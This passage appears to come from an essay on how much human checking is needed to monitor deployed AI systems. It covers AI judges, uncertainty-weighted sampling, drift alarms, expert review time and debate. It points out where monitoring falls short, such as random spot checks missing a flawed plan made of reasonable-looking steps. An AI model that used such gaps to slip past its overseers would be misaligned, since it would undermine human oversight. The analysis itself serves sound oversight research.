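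Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can save at most half of the labels, and they found even smaller savings in their experiments. Adding more AI judges may not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that a panel of 32 matched the spread of human opinion on three language tasks only about as well as two to four people would.

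Choosing which decisions to check can save more labels. In *Active Statistical Inference* (2024), Zrnic and Candès give a case a higher chance of a human label when the AI is less certain about it. To keep the estimate right on average, they divide each correction by that chance, so a mistake found in a case with a 2% chance of a label counts 50 times. On data from surveys, a census and protein research, the method needed about 70% to 85% fewer labels than ordinary random sampling without AI, and roughly 20% to 60% fewer than prediction-powered inference on a uniform random sample.

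Checking uncertain decisions more often works only if the AI's uncertainty is a reasonable guide to its errors. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) shows that when uncertainty is poorly estimated, this method can do worse than choosing at random. To guard against this, Zrnic and Candès mix it with random selection, by default in equal parts when labels arrive one by one. With an overall budget of 1%, every decision then has at least a 0.5% chance of being checked, however certain the AI is.

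In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine AI judgements with Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm. They monitored a small language model as it answered questions, and made the questions harder from step 200. The model's average error passed the tolerated limit at step 280. At each step they used 15 AI labels and one correct label, which came from an answer key instead of a person.

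| Labels used | Average step of the alarm | Steps after passing the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels only | 530 | 250 |
| With the weakest AI labeller | 509 | 229 |
| With the strongest AI labeller | 450 | 170 |

AI labels shortened the delay by 8% to 32%. That is useful, but much less than you might expect from the savings from active selection. Even the best version needed 170 correct labels after the limit was passed.

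Labelling more after an alarm also makes later estimates harder, because the data then depend on earlier results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most prediction-powered methods for evaluating AI assume that earlier answers don't affect what people label next. The simplest precaution is to continue the original random sampling and analyse those labels separately.

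### When one check takes an hour

These sample sizes are numbers of checks, but a developer's costs depend on how long each check takes. Ibarz and colleagues' labellers took about five seconds to compare two short Atari clips. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, experts took over an hour on average for each comparison of finished work. A careful check of an agent's day-long task might take half a day. The table shows what a team with 100 hours of reviewing time a week could do.

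| Time per check | Checks per week | Time for 610 checks | Time for 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 75,000 | 49 minutes of work | 4 hours of work |
| 1 hour | 100 | 6 weeks | 30 weeks |
| 4 hours | 25 | 24 weeks | 2.3 years |

If the team released a new version every 40 days, as Meta did with its chat model in early 2025, it would replace each version before completing enough hour-long checks to detect a 5-point fall. It could combine checks from several versions, but the result would be an average across models, most of which it no longer used.

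AI judges do little to reduce the human labelling needed for work of this kind. In *GDPval*, an automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. If the grader and the experts each favour either side about equally often, 66% agreement means a correlation of 0.32, which would reduce the number of human labels needed by only about 10%. Replacing the grader with a second expert would raise that to only about 18%, so much of the difficulty comes from disagreement among the experts.

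A reviewer could instead check a few random steps of a long task. This takes less work, but it can miss a plan that is wrong even though each step looks reasonable, and the reviewer still has to learn enough about the task to judge a step. Debate can also shorten the work, because the two AI systems narrow their disagreement to one small point and the judge rules only on that. The amount of work in a check then depends less on the length of the task, but the result depends on the debaters finding the point that matters.
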